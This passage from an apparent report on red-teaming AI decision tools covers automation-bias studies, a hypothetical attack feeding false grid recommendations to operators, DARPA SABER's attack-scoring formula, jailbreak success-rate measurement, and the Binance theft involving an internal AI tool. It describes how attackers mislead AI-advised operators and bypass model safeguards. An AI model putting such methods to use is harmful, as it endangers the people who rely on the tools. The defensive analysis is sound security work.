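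Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it. Their totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice. If so, a participant who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

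Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

The cadets' lower error rate is probably real, but the study cannot show what caused it. The cadets scored 77% during practice, against 52% for the public, and knew more about AI. They also took part in 2025, whereas the public survey dates from 2022. The adjusted estimates account for some of these differences, but not for every difference between West Point cadets and the public. The experiment did not test errors of omission, and no participant faced consequences for a wrong answer.

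The experimenters planted the wrong advice at random, whereas an attacker would choose the moment and the case. In the grid example, the intruder would wait for a stormy night and give a false recommendation about a line that was already heavily loaded, so that the dangerous action looked reasonable. The error rates in these experiments therefore probably underestimate how often a capable attacker would mislead operators.

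#### Experts and time pressure

Much of the research on automation bias used people with no stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias gave domain experts a task that matched their work. Three other studies that did the same found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. The survey's counts are approximate because its subtotals do not quite add up to nine, but the pattern is clear enough.

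This should partly reassure an employer of experienced operators, because an expert who knows the grid can recognise an absurd recommendation. But expertise helps less when the advice is plausible and the readings on the screen support it, and a competent intruder would try to create both conditions.

Studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. In theory it should, because people in a hurry have less attention to spare. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites earlier work in which time pressure increased reliance and other work in which it reduced it, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Time pressure may reduce reliance because considering advice also takes time, so a hurried expert may ignore it. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its operators are most likely to accept bad advice on the busiest shift, and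 has to test several levels of workload.

### Blaming the wrong tool

Each piece of advice in the aircraft task led to one immediate decision, but in a control room the harm from bad advice may appear an hour later, after advice from several tools. Operators then have to work out which tool to stop using.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval battle game. They analysed data from 26 of their 30 participants, all video game players aged 18 to 39. Each participant played six games as a commander with five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the commander's own carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's carrier. Participants made a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each decision.

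The defensive adviser was the greater problem. It tended to send several aircraft at a time as soon as the enemy arrived, although players scored better when they waited and sent them gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less. After a bad game, however, many participants who had been attacking early switched to attacking late and left their defence as it was, even though the defence had done more to cause the loss.

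Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants blamed the wrong adviser, but they infer this from what participants did in the next game. They also offer a more ordinary explanation, which is that participants may have thought their defence was too thin and kept aircraft in reserve. A cautious player could do that without blaming the offensive adviser.

The experiment also had no group that received immediate feedback on each decision, so it cannot show that the delay caused the mistake. Participants could see a running score during play, so the feedback was only partly delayed. The sample of 26 gamers was small, although each contributed several pairs of games to the analysis.

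The result is still a useful warning, because the same error would be harmful in an attack. Suppose the control room has one tool that forecasts demand and another that recommends switching actions. An intruder alters the forecast at 16:00, the switching tool makes a sensible recommendation based on it, and a line overloads at 17:40. The operators may turn off the switching tool, because it gave the last piece of advice, and go on using the corrupted forecast. They would appear to have noticed the attack and stopped relying on the tool, but the attack would continue. Exercises with more than one tool should therefore record when the operators become suspicious and which tool they suspect.

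### Old data and the Minab strike

An AI tool can mislead its users even when no one attacks it. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system that helps find and select targets. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

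Until it does, the strike cannot count as a proven case of automation bias. But if the reports about outdated intelligence are right, the strike shows a weakness that security checks would miss. A record that was accurate when it was made can be false by the time someone uses it, and comparing it with a clean copy would reveal nothing wrong because nobody has tampered with it. The grid tool has the same weakness if its software reuses the last measurement from a substation that has stopped reporting.

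Speed makes outdated data harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which an American unit of twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. With so few people involved, there may be nobody who happens to know that a building has changed use.

The alleged causes also need different remedies. Showing the age of every record would help against outdated intelligence, while ignored warnings require a rule that halts the action until someone has dealt with the warning. Training people to rely less on AI would do little about either problem.

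### Which remedies work

#### Explanations and confidence displays

Results are mixed on whether explaining an AI tool's answers reduces blind trust in it. In the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. These findings are compatible, because an explanation that is hard to check only gives operators another reason to believe the tool.

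During an attack, a tool's explanation rests on the same false readings as its recommendation, so it helps the operator only if it points to evidence from another source. Suppose the grid tool explains that a line will overload because one named substation reports an unusually high flow. An operator can check this with one phone call. A chart of the thirty inputs that most influenced the model would be just as accurate, but nobody could check it during a storm.

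Statements of confidence have a similar problem. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. They interpret the result as a sign of well-judged trust, but the cadets were responding sensibly to an uninformative claim. An attacker who could change such a label, or make the model give false readings with high confidence, could exploit that response.

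Parakh and Feigh showed half their participants a confidence score with each recommendation. The score measured how strongly the AI preferred an action, not how likely the action was to succeed. Their analysis of how people changed strategy pooled the two groups, so it gives no evidence that the score helped. A company that wants to display confidence should first check that the tool is right about 90% of the time when it displays 90% confidence, then repeat the check with manipulated data.

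#### Deciding first, and making refusal easy

People rely less on wrong advice if they have to give their own answer before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. This is probably the best-supported remedy here, but it does not remove the problem. Every participant in the West Point experiment answered first, and the cadets still switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of the rounds in which the AI was wrong. The rate might well have been higher if they had seen the advice immediately, as most operators do.

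Deciding first also takes time and gives up much of the benefit of a tool bought to save effort. In the control room, it would make sense to require this step only for actions that could cut off the hospitals' district.

A cheaper remedy is to make bad advice easy to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. If operators can accept a switching action with one click but must give a reason on a form to refuse it, the screen design encourages over-reliance. The company can instead ask for the reason after the shift.

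#### Training

The case for training is plausible but weaker than its supporters suggest. Kahn and colleagues think that the cadets' military and AI education may explain their better judgement. Their study cannot prove this, as they acknowledge, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. A proper test would train half of a group of similar operators and then show all of them both good and bad advice.

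The test needs to include good advice, because bad advice alone would not show whether the training had merely made people more suspicious, as the misinformation game did. The Navy's planned responses may have a more lasting benefit, because they tell crews how to respond to a threat as well as what to watch for. Operators who doubt a tool lose less by acting on that doubt if they know whom to call and how to work without the tool.

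DOT&E reports that the commands responsible for defending North America have tried out written procedures for staff who use language models to summarise documents. The procedures are meant to let staff save time without losing accuracy. DOT&E gives no results yet, and the project is about ordinary errors rather than attacks.

#### A second reviewer

None of the experiments described here compared one operator with two, so the case for adding a second is mainly arithmetic. In the invented exercise, operators accepted 25% of the manipulated recommendations. If a second operator with the same skill judged each recommendation independently, and either could refuse it, both would accept 6.25% of the manipulated ones (0.25 × 0.25). The pair would also refuse 19% of sound recommendations, compared with 10% for a single operator.

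The benefit of adding a second operator depends on how independently that person judges. If the second operator agrees with the first in 80% of cases and thinks independently in the rest, about 21% of manipulated recommendations would get past both, only slightly fewer than with one operator. The organization would be paying a second salary, and everyone would think the system was safer than it was.

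The West Point results suggest that such agreement is a real risk, because participants changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI. A colleague who has seen the same false readings and approves them may therefore be about as persuasive as the tool. Using a second AI as the reviewer does not avoid this problem. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that look for weaknesses in software also rely too much on their tools.

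A second reviewer is most likely to help if they use different evidence and commit to a judgment before hearing the first operator's opinion. In the control room, one person could phone the substation for the meter reading and write it down before looking at the tool's recommendation.

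## How attacks are scored: damage, time and cost

An organisation that has found several ways to attack its tool has to decide which to defend against first, because remedies such as a second reviewer are too expensive to use everywhere. An attack that always misleads operators but takes a year to prepare may matter less than one that works half the time and takes an afternoon. The US defence research agency DARPA has a formula that combines damage, time and cost in one number. It comes from SABER, the programme that produced the diagram of eight attack points described earlier.

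### The SABER programme

DARPA created SABER because the security risks of AI on the battlefield are largely unknown. In a SIGNAL Media interview, *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. SABER's hypothesis, according to Bastian's slides, is that a red team with the latest techniques can assess these systems more effectively than one without them. The techniques are physical attacks (such as printed patterns), adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. The programme covers AI that interprets data, such as camera images, but not generative AI.

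Three groups take part. Research performers, mostly companies, develop attack techniques, and one of them combines the techniques into a toolkit. The blue teams own the systems under test. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and assesses their effects.

The government team therefore does work that a conventional exercise would divide between the red team and the white cell. According to Bastian's solicitation for proposals, the programme's score mainly reflects this team's own performance. This arrangement need not bias the results, but they would be more credible if someone outside the team checked the figures for damage, time and cost.

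| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across terrain to a goal | Complete reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical, thermal |
| Performance measure | Average speed when driving itself | Share of missions completed |
| Place in the 24-month schedule | Months 5–13 | Months 14–22 |

Average speed is a good measure of attacks that make the vehicle slow down or stop. It may miss a silent failure, such as when an attack sends the vehicle the wrong way at full speed.

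Each exercise is a nine-month cycle with week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing techniques to set a baseline. The later experiments add new techniques, and DARPA expects the score to rise 10%, 20% and then 40% above the baseline.

This design is a weak test of the hypothesis because, by month nine, the red team will have both better tools and the experience of three earlier attacks on the same system. A fairer comparison would add a second team of equal skill and experience, limited to the old techniques.

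The red team's access could also change between experiments. The solicitation rules out giving the team passwords, built-in backdoors or model weights in advance. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes plans to try several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. An attack developed with full knowledge should take less time, so scores are comparable only between attacks developed with the same level of access.

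#### Progress by December 2026

DARPA planned to start in November 2025 but awarded at least two of the contracts in February 2026. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists one for Lockheed Martin worth up to $4.7 million (*HR001126CE029*) and one for BAE Systems worth up to $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

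If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise started in June and three of its four experiments should be over. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. No results were public by early December 2026. Few details may ever appear, because participants in the experiments need a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

### The formula

The score is called AI red team effectiveness, or *R*:

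*R* = 1 / (θP·*P* + θT·*T* + θC·*C*)

- *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. It is 1 if the attack does nothing and 0 if the system fails completely.
- *T* is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- *C* is the cost of doing so, scaled in the same way.
- The three θ values are weights that sum to one and express how much each quantity matters.

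A good attack leaves little performance intact and needs little time or money, so all three quantities are small and *R* is large. The lowest possible score is 1, and there is no upper limit.

In the earlier grid exercise, operators scored 85% with a sound tool and 55% with an attacked one, so *P* would be 55/85, or about 0.65. *P* does not include their score without the tool, so it cannot show whether they should have switched the tool off.

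The next table uses invented values, with weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | Weighted sum | *R* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.500 | 2.00 | – |
| More damaging and slightly faster | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 2.67 | +33% |
| Equally damaging and much faster | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.400 | 2.50 | +25% |

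The last attack exceeds the programme's 20% target although it does no more damage than the baseline. It is a greater threat because it takes a third of the time, but someone who reads only that effectiveness rose by 25% will probably assume that the attacks did more damage.

The formula can give an attack that has no effect on performance about the same score as the baseline attack, which halves the system's performance. If such an attack (*P* = 1) takes almost no time or money, its weighted sum is just over 0.5 and its score is just under 2. An organisation that borrows the formula should set a minimum level of damage and score only the attacks that reach it.

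#### Weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose attack A destroys most of the system's performance but is slow and expensive, while attack B does modest damage quickly and cheaply.

| | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R* with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | *R* with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 2.94 |
| Attack B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.22 | 1.67 |

B ranks first under the first set of weights and A under the second. If time and cost have equal weights, the ranking changes when the weight on performance passes about 0.58.

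Either set of weights can be reasonable, depending on the attacker. A company worried about criminals who will move on to an easier target might put more weight on time and cost. One worried about a foreign intelligence service, which has plenty of time and money, should put most of the weight on damage. Evaluators should set the weights before they see the results, because setting them afterwards often lets them choose the winner. Bastian's solicitation allows different weights for the ground and drone exercises, so a higher *R* for the drone would not show that it was easier to attack.

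Scaling has a similar effect to weighting. If *T* is the time taken divided by a maximum, doubling the maximum cuts the baseline attack's *T* from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises *R* from 2 to 2.35, although the attack has not changed. DARPA will set the scale for each exercise after its baseline experiment, and then has to keep it fixed for the percentage targets to be meaningful.

An attacker's costs may be very different from a red team's. DARPA will count computing resources and told bidders that their research costs would affect the score, which makes sense for comparing red teams. But a technique that cost a contractor a million dollars to develop may cost almost nothing to reuse once someone has published it. An intruder in the grid company's network might have bought a stolen password for a few dollars, while the company's red team spent a month getting in.

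Averaging across runs can also mislead. If two runs have weighted sums of 0.2 and 0.8, their *R* values are 5 and 1.25, which average about 3.1. Averaging the weighted sums first gives 0.5, and so an *R* of 2. One very successful run can dominate an average of *R* values, so a report needs to state which method it uses. Reporting *P*, *T* and *C* separately for each run avoids most of these problems and lets readers apply their own weights.

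### Two apparent inconsistencies

Bastian's slides define *P* as *N* divided by *B*, where *B* is performance without an attack and *N* is performance under attack. For the drone, however, the table gives *B* as the mission success rate and *N* as the mission failure rate.

Suppose the drone completes 90% of its missions normally and 30% under attack. If *P* is calculated from the two success rates, it is 30/90, or 0.33. If *N* is the failure rate instead, *P* is 70/90, or 0.78. Under that definition, a more damaging attack would raise *P* and lower the red team's score, and if every mission failed, *P* would be 100/90, or 1.11, which is above its permitted maximum.

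The solicitation defines *P* as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, a ratio between zero and one. So the slide's table probably lists the red team's aims, not the quantity to put in the formula. Its entry for the ground vehicle, "Minimize average autonomy speed", also reads like an aim.

The other problem is that a note in the slides describes 1/*R* as "a proxy measure for operational security risk". 1/*R* is the weighted sum, which falls as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper, so it moves in the opposite direction to risk. In the worked example, it drops from 0.5 to 0.375 when the attack gets worse. The solicitation's account of the score does not include this claim.

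1/*R* is better understood as a measure of how well the system resists attack than as a measure of risk. Other things equal, a higher *R* means more risk, but *R* isn't a measure of risk either, because it leaves out how likely anyone is to try the attack and how much a failed mission would matter.

### The missing operator

*R* has no term for whether operators noticed the attack, stopped relying on the system or finished the task another way. Yet DARPA has stated that the red team's effectiveness will depend on degrading both the system and the decisions of "a human on-the-loop". The machines steer themselves, but this person supervises them and can step in.

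People could affect the score indirectly if the missions include a supervisor who can take over, but *P* would then mix the software's failures with the supervisor's rescues. Suppose a drone completes all its missions when nobody attacks it. One attack misleads it on all ten flights, and the supervisor notices and saves six. Another attack misleads it on four of ten flights, and the supervisor notices nothing. *P* is 0.6 in both cases, although the supervisor did well in the first and failed in the second.

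The formula has no separate term for stealth either, although DARPA plans to experiment with stealth in both exercises. If two attacks do equal damage and only one leaves the operators unaware, that difference does not change *R*. Anyone who uses the formula for a decision tool should also report the time stamps and override rates from the same runs.

### Other scores

Most attack tests and defence exercises use simpler scores than *R*, each of which leaves out something different.

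| Score | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks, or of attackers' goals, that succeed | The number of tries, and the harm each success did |
| Time to compromise | Time from a stated start to a stated result | Preparation, and runs in which the attack never worked |
| Competition points | Services and work kept going, minus penalties | Which part of the job a team did badly |

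#### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the standard score in research on attacking AI, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). It is often hard to compare between studies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined studies of jailbreaks, which are techniques for making a language model comply with requests it should refuse.

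One study compared a new jailbreak with an established one but gave them different numbers of tries. For each harmful request, the researchers collected 392 answers with the new method and picked the most promising, but collected only one with the established method. The new method succeeded on 89% of requests and the established one on 31%. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

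Chouldechova and colleagues then put each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, 50 times without any jailbreak, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though success was judged slightly differently. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may therefore have come from repeated tries rather than from the attack techniques.

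Persistence also matters in attacks on a decision tool. If the grid tool issues new recommendations every five minutes, an intruder with a 1% chance each time would probably succeed at least once within 33 hours, provided the chances were independent and nobody noticed the failures. The success rate over many tries is the right measure for an attacker who can continue unnoticed or rehearse on a copy of the tool, while the single-try rate suits one who will be caught after one failure. Readers of a report that gives only "90% success" can't tell which of the two rates it is.

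A person or another AI model also has to decide which attacks count as successes, and this judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which exactly half of all attacks really succeed. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet on average reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This can happen if the judge mostly overlooks real successes on the first system and mostly counts failures as successes on the second. The apparent difference in safety between the two systems would then come entirely from the judge's errors.

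The test cases can be wrong too. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation in a published set of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. For the grid tool, experienced engineers should check before the exercise that every switching action labelled dangerous really is.

A success rate also depends on who is attacking. *ASTRA* (2025) reports on a red team that competed in tournaments against AI coding assistants built by other teams. After the red team changed its method between two tournaments, its success rate against one assistant rose from 22% to over 90% on questions about software security. The assistant may also have changed, and because the teams were anonymous, the researchers had to match them across tournaments by the wording of their assistants' refusals. Even so, a low success rate is poor evidence that a tool is safe, because the red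 team may have been weak.

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives partial credit for how far an attack gets along a known harmful path, and separately measures how well the AI does its normal work. Partial credit would be useful in the control room, where an attack may alter the readings and change the tool's recommendation but fail because the operator refuses to follow it. Under a plain success rate, that attack would count the same as one that never got into the network. Measuring normal work shows when a defence protects the tool but leaves it unable to do its job.

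*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) scores attacks with a success count, which reflects the variety of attacks the red team discovers. An attack success rate would not show this variety, because a red team can score 100% by exploiting one weakness repeatedly. For defence, the paper uses a success rate, the share of cases in which the blue team repairs the system.

#### Time to compromise

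Time to compromise, like recovery time, depends on where the clock starts and stops. The clock can start when the red team first tries to enter the network or when it receives an account through a white card. It can stop at the break-in, at the first altered recommendation or at the first mission effect.

Red teams should time preparation and delivery separately. SABER's *T* combines them, although a red team might spend a month calculating false measurements and a few seconds inserting them. Preparation time matters to anyone estimating how many attackers could carry out the attack. Operators and defenders can respond only to what happens in their own network, so the time from entry to harm matters more to them.

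That time is most useful when compared with how long the defenders take. Suppose the grid company's defenders usually find and remove an intruder within two hours. A red team that cuts its attack from six hours to four gets a better score under *R*, but the defenders would still usually stop it. A cut from 130 minutes to 110 is much smaller, but the attack would then usually finish before the defenders could stop it. Reports should also include the runs in which the red team never succeeded, as well as those in which operators never noticed an attack.

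#### Points in defence competitions

Unlike SABER, student cyber defence competitions score the defenders. In the United States' National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), teams run a business network while a red team of professionals attacks it. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), teams earn points for keeping services running and completing business tasks. They lose points when the red team gets in, when services fall below the agreed standard and when they use recovery services.

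A thorough incident report can reduce the penalty for a successful attack, so defenders benefit from detecting attacks they failed to prevent. Under the rules, a team can also be disqualified for tricking the scoring software into counting a broken service as working. Control room staff face a similar temptation if they know that the white cell is measuring only how soon the tool comes back on.

The northeast regional competition gives half the points for services and half for business tasks, according to NECCDL, and red team activity can remove up to half of the possible total. Consider two invented teams:

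| | Services (of 50) | Tasks (of 50) | Red team penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything connected | 45 | 40 | −30 | 55 |
| Disconnects whatever looks suspicious | 33 | 32 | −10 | 55 |

The totals are equal, but the first team needs better security and the second needs to keep more of the business running. If the first team won back 15 points through its incident reports, it would finish well ahead. NECCDL also warns that very poor reports may increase the penalty, which discourages teams from reporting everything unusual as an attack.

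These rules come closer to measuring operational control than *R* does, because they give points for noticing an attack and continuing to work. But they don't measure whether people stop relying on a compromised AI tool. If an employer copied the rule that deducts points for recovery help, it could also teach operators to delay asking for help, which they should do early when they suspect an attack.

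The weights, like SABER's, are a matter of choice. In another student contest, automated service checks count for only 20% of the score, according to ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*. A team also plays ordinary users of the network, and its reports count towards the result under ISEAGE's *Competition Rules*. A test of a decision tool could usefully count users' reports too, because an automatic check may find that a server is responding when its users cannot do their work.

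Points are better for ranking teams than for judging whether any of them is good enough, and even a ranking requires equal conditions. At the national final in April 2026, a defence team made up entirely of Anthropic's AI agents finished seventh of 11 (The Star, *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown*, 2026). But two members of the red team, who relied heavily on AI themselves, attacked the AI team while their colleagues attacked the students. The AI team's rank therefore depends partly on how those two compared with the other attackers.

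## What is recorded about real attacks on AI systems

A score such as *R* ranks attacks by damage, time and cost, but not by how likely anyone is to try them. For ordinary computer networks, testers can build realistic scenarios from a *threat record*, the documented body of real attacks, techniques and weaknesses. The record for AI systems is growing quickly, but much of it describes experiments by researchers, and it is a poor guide to how often attackers manipulate AI tools.

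### What a conventional red team can look up

Many red teams start with ATT&CK, a free catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013. It lists *tactics*, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting into a network, and *techniques*, which are ways of achieving them, such as logging in with a stolen account. A technique's entry typically includes groups that have used it, the evidence for this and ways to detect it.

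Testers identify software flaws using CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a system that has given publicly known flaws unique numbers since 1999. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep logs. The entry names the product and the affected versions, so a power company can check whether it runs one of them. A CVE number does not mean anyone has used the flaw in an attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have exploited.

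Governments and security companies also publish intelligence on particular groups. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into energy and water companies, among others, and kept its access to some victims for at least five years. It relied on stolen accounts and administrative tools already on the victims' machines. A red team could copy this behaviour in the grid control room. If managers called the scenario far-fetched, the team could point to cases in their own industry.

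This record is also incomplete, because it covers only what somebody noticed. But a break-in often leaves files and records of logins and network traffic that investigators can examine months later, and they have decades of practice doing so.

### Records of attacks on AI

#### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's counterpart for AI is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which has the same layout as ATT&CK and adds case studies.

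| ATLAS release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | About 101 | About 69 | 57 |

The first two rows come from release notes, MITRE ATLAS (2021) and MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The technique counts for 2026 come from CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, which advises readers to cite a release because the totals keep changing. The count of 57 case studies comes from an undated description by the training company EC-Council, which gives the same total of 170 techniques and sub-techniques as CyberDefenders.

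The number of case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue rose by 73% between the last two releases, but MITRE was also putting more work into the catalogue, so the rise doesn't mean that attacks increased. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, one project helped update and expand ATLAS with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and helped produce its first rapid report on an emerging incident.

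EC-Council calls all 57 "real-world case studies", which is misleading because ATLAS includes demonstrations as well as attacks. The 15 case studies in the October 2021 release can be sorted by who acted:

| Who acted | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile outsiders | 3 | Fraudsters who deceived the face recognition of a Chinese tax system; users who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse; someone who fed altered malware samples to the scanning service VirusTotal |
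| Researchers and red teams | 11 | Kaspersky staff who attacked their own company's malware detector |
| A researcher who found an exposed server | 1 | A misconfiguration at the face recognition company Clearview AI |

Only a fifth of the cases were hostile attacks. That proportion may well have changed, since the catalogue has almost quadrupled, but a total that includes other kinds of cases does not show how many real attacks have been documented.

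In September 2025, MITRE began to grade the evidence for each technique in ATLAS. A technique is *feasible* if it has worked in research, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system, and *realized* if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The release notes give no total for each grade, so anyone who wants the number of realized techniques has to count them in the data file. A grade of realized shows only that an attacker has used the technique at least once, not whether its use is common.

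#### Incident databases and vulnerability listings

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, holds well over a thousand reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. They include crashes of self-driving cars, wrongful arrests after face recognition errors, and frauds that used faked voices. A crash may involve no attacker, and voice fraudsters use AI as a tool rather than attack it. The database is useful for studying what goes wrong with AI, but its total is a very poor guide to how often anyone attacks an AI system.

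The AI Vulnerability Database also mixes reports of security flaws with reports of biased or unreliable answers. A biased model may do serious harm, but a red team cannot treat its bias as evidence of what attackers do.

#### CISA's playbook

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, describes how companies can share details of AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and with each other. It is not a collection of cases. The playbook drew on two tabletop exercises, which CISA designed to capture information beyond what conventional cybersecurity incidents involve. For the grid tool, that could mean recording the altered measurements and the model's answers as well as the stolen account.

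CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook is voluntary, which limits what it can add to the record of attacks. *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion piece by a former US security official, makes this point and argues that the playbook will work only if participants trust one another. A company that reports an incident risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to other companies. Anything it shares may also stay among the participants, where outside testers cannot use it.

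### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of its own AI tools played a part. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The attack is unusually well documented for one so recent, but the AI tool's role is the least clear part.

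The fullest account of Binance's own report is Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. The main steps were:

| Date | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet engineer's computer through a tampered software tool, which the engineer found through a search advertisement. Binance replaced the computer and its credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. |
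| September | Posed as an employer and got a second engineer to download a coding "assignment" that contained malware. |
| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of the first engineer and of a third. |
| 29 October | Used the first engineer's stolen credentials from the third engineer's computer to run a malicious script. |

Within four minutes, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets had sent 233 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that an alert about large transfers led staff to investigate, but the last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first. Staff still did not control the wallets after noticing the theft. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and staff had to work out new procedures during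 the attack to revoke the attackers' authorisations.

Binance has not publicly explained what the AI tool did on 20 October. The attackers may have tricked the model with hidden instructions, or they may have typed ordinary requests into an assistant that had too much access to other people's computers. In the second case, the model worked as its designers intended and was not manipulated. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods and later rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests that excessive access was part of the problem, but it does not rule out manipulation of the model.

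Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the attack was the victim's AI. Segal said the other steps, from the fake recruiter to the reused credentials, were classic methods and "none of it required a model". Segal also called the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

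Landymore's (2026) title, *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to staff who had AI write their software. Muncaster's more detailed account gives little support for this, since it describes an infected download, a fake interview and a misused internal tool. Constantin writes in the opening sentence that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. But in the sequence that Constantin and Muncaster both describe, the tool helped the attackers reach two engineers' computers, and they used stolen credentials for the rest of the attack.

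Segal's reading fits the published facts best. The theft is good evidence that an internal AI tool can help an intruder move through a company, but not that attackers can manipulate recommendations without the operator noticing, because no operator was relying on the tool's advice when the money was stolen.

The account may still change. On the night of the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. The fuller report, which mentioned the AI tool, followed four days later. Binance has since hired three outside firms, including Google's Mandiant, to review its security, according to *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026). If the firms publish what the tool did, ATLAS and similar catalogues could classify the case properly.

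### Why the record is thin and unstable

#### Models change

A CVE entry about a particular version of an installed program remains true because that version doesn't change, but a supplier that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the model overnight without renaming it or telling customers. A red team that finds a weakness in March may have tested a model that no longer exists in June. Pandey and Bhujang's log-reading experiment showed that older results can be a poor predictor of a real model's behaviour.

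An update can also accidentally remove a weakness or bring one back. If engineers retrain the grid tool to predict storm loads better, it may become more or less sensitive to falsified measurements, and they will not know which until someone repeats the attack. With ordinary software, an engineer can often fix the faulty line of code and check that the fix is still there in the next version. This is harder with a model because its weakness is usually spread across millions of numbers.

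#### Behaviour does not fit a software form

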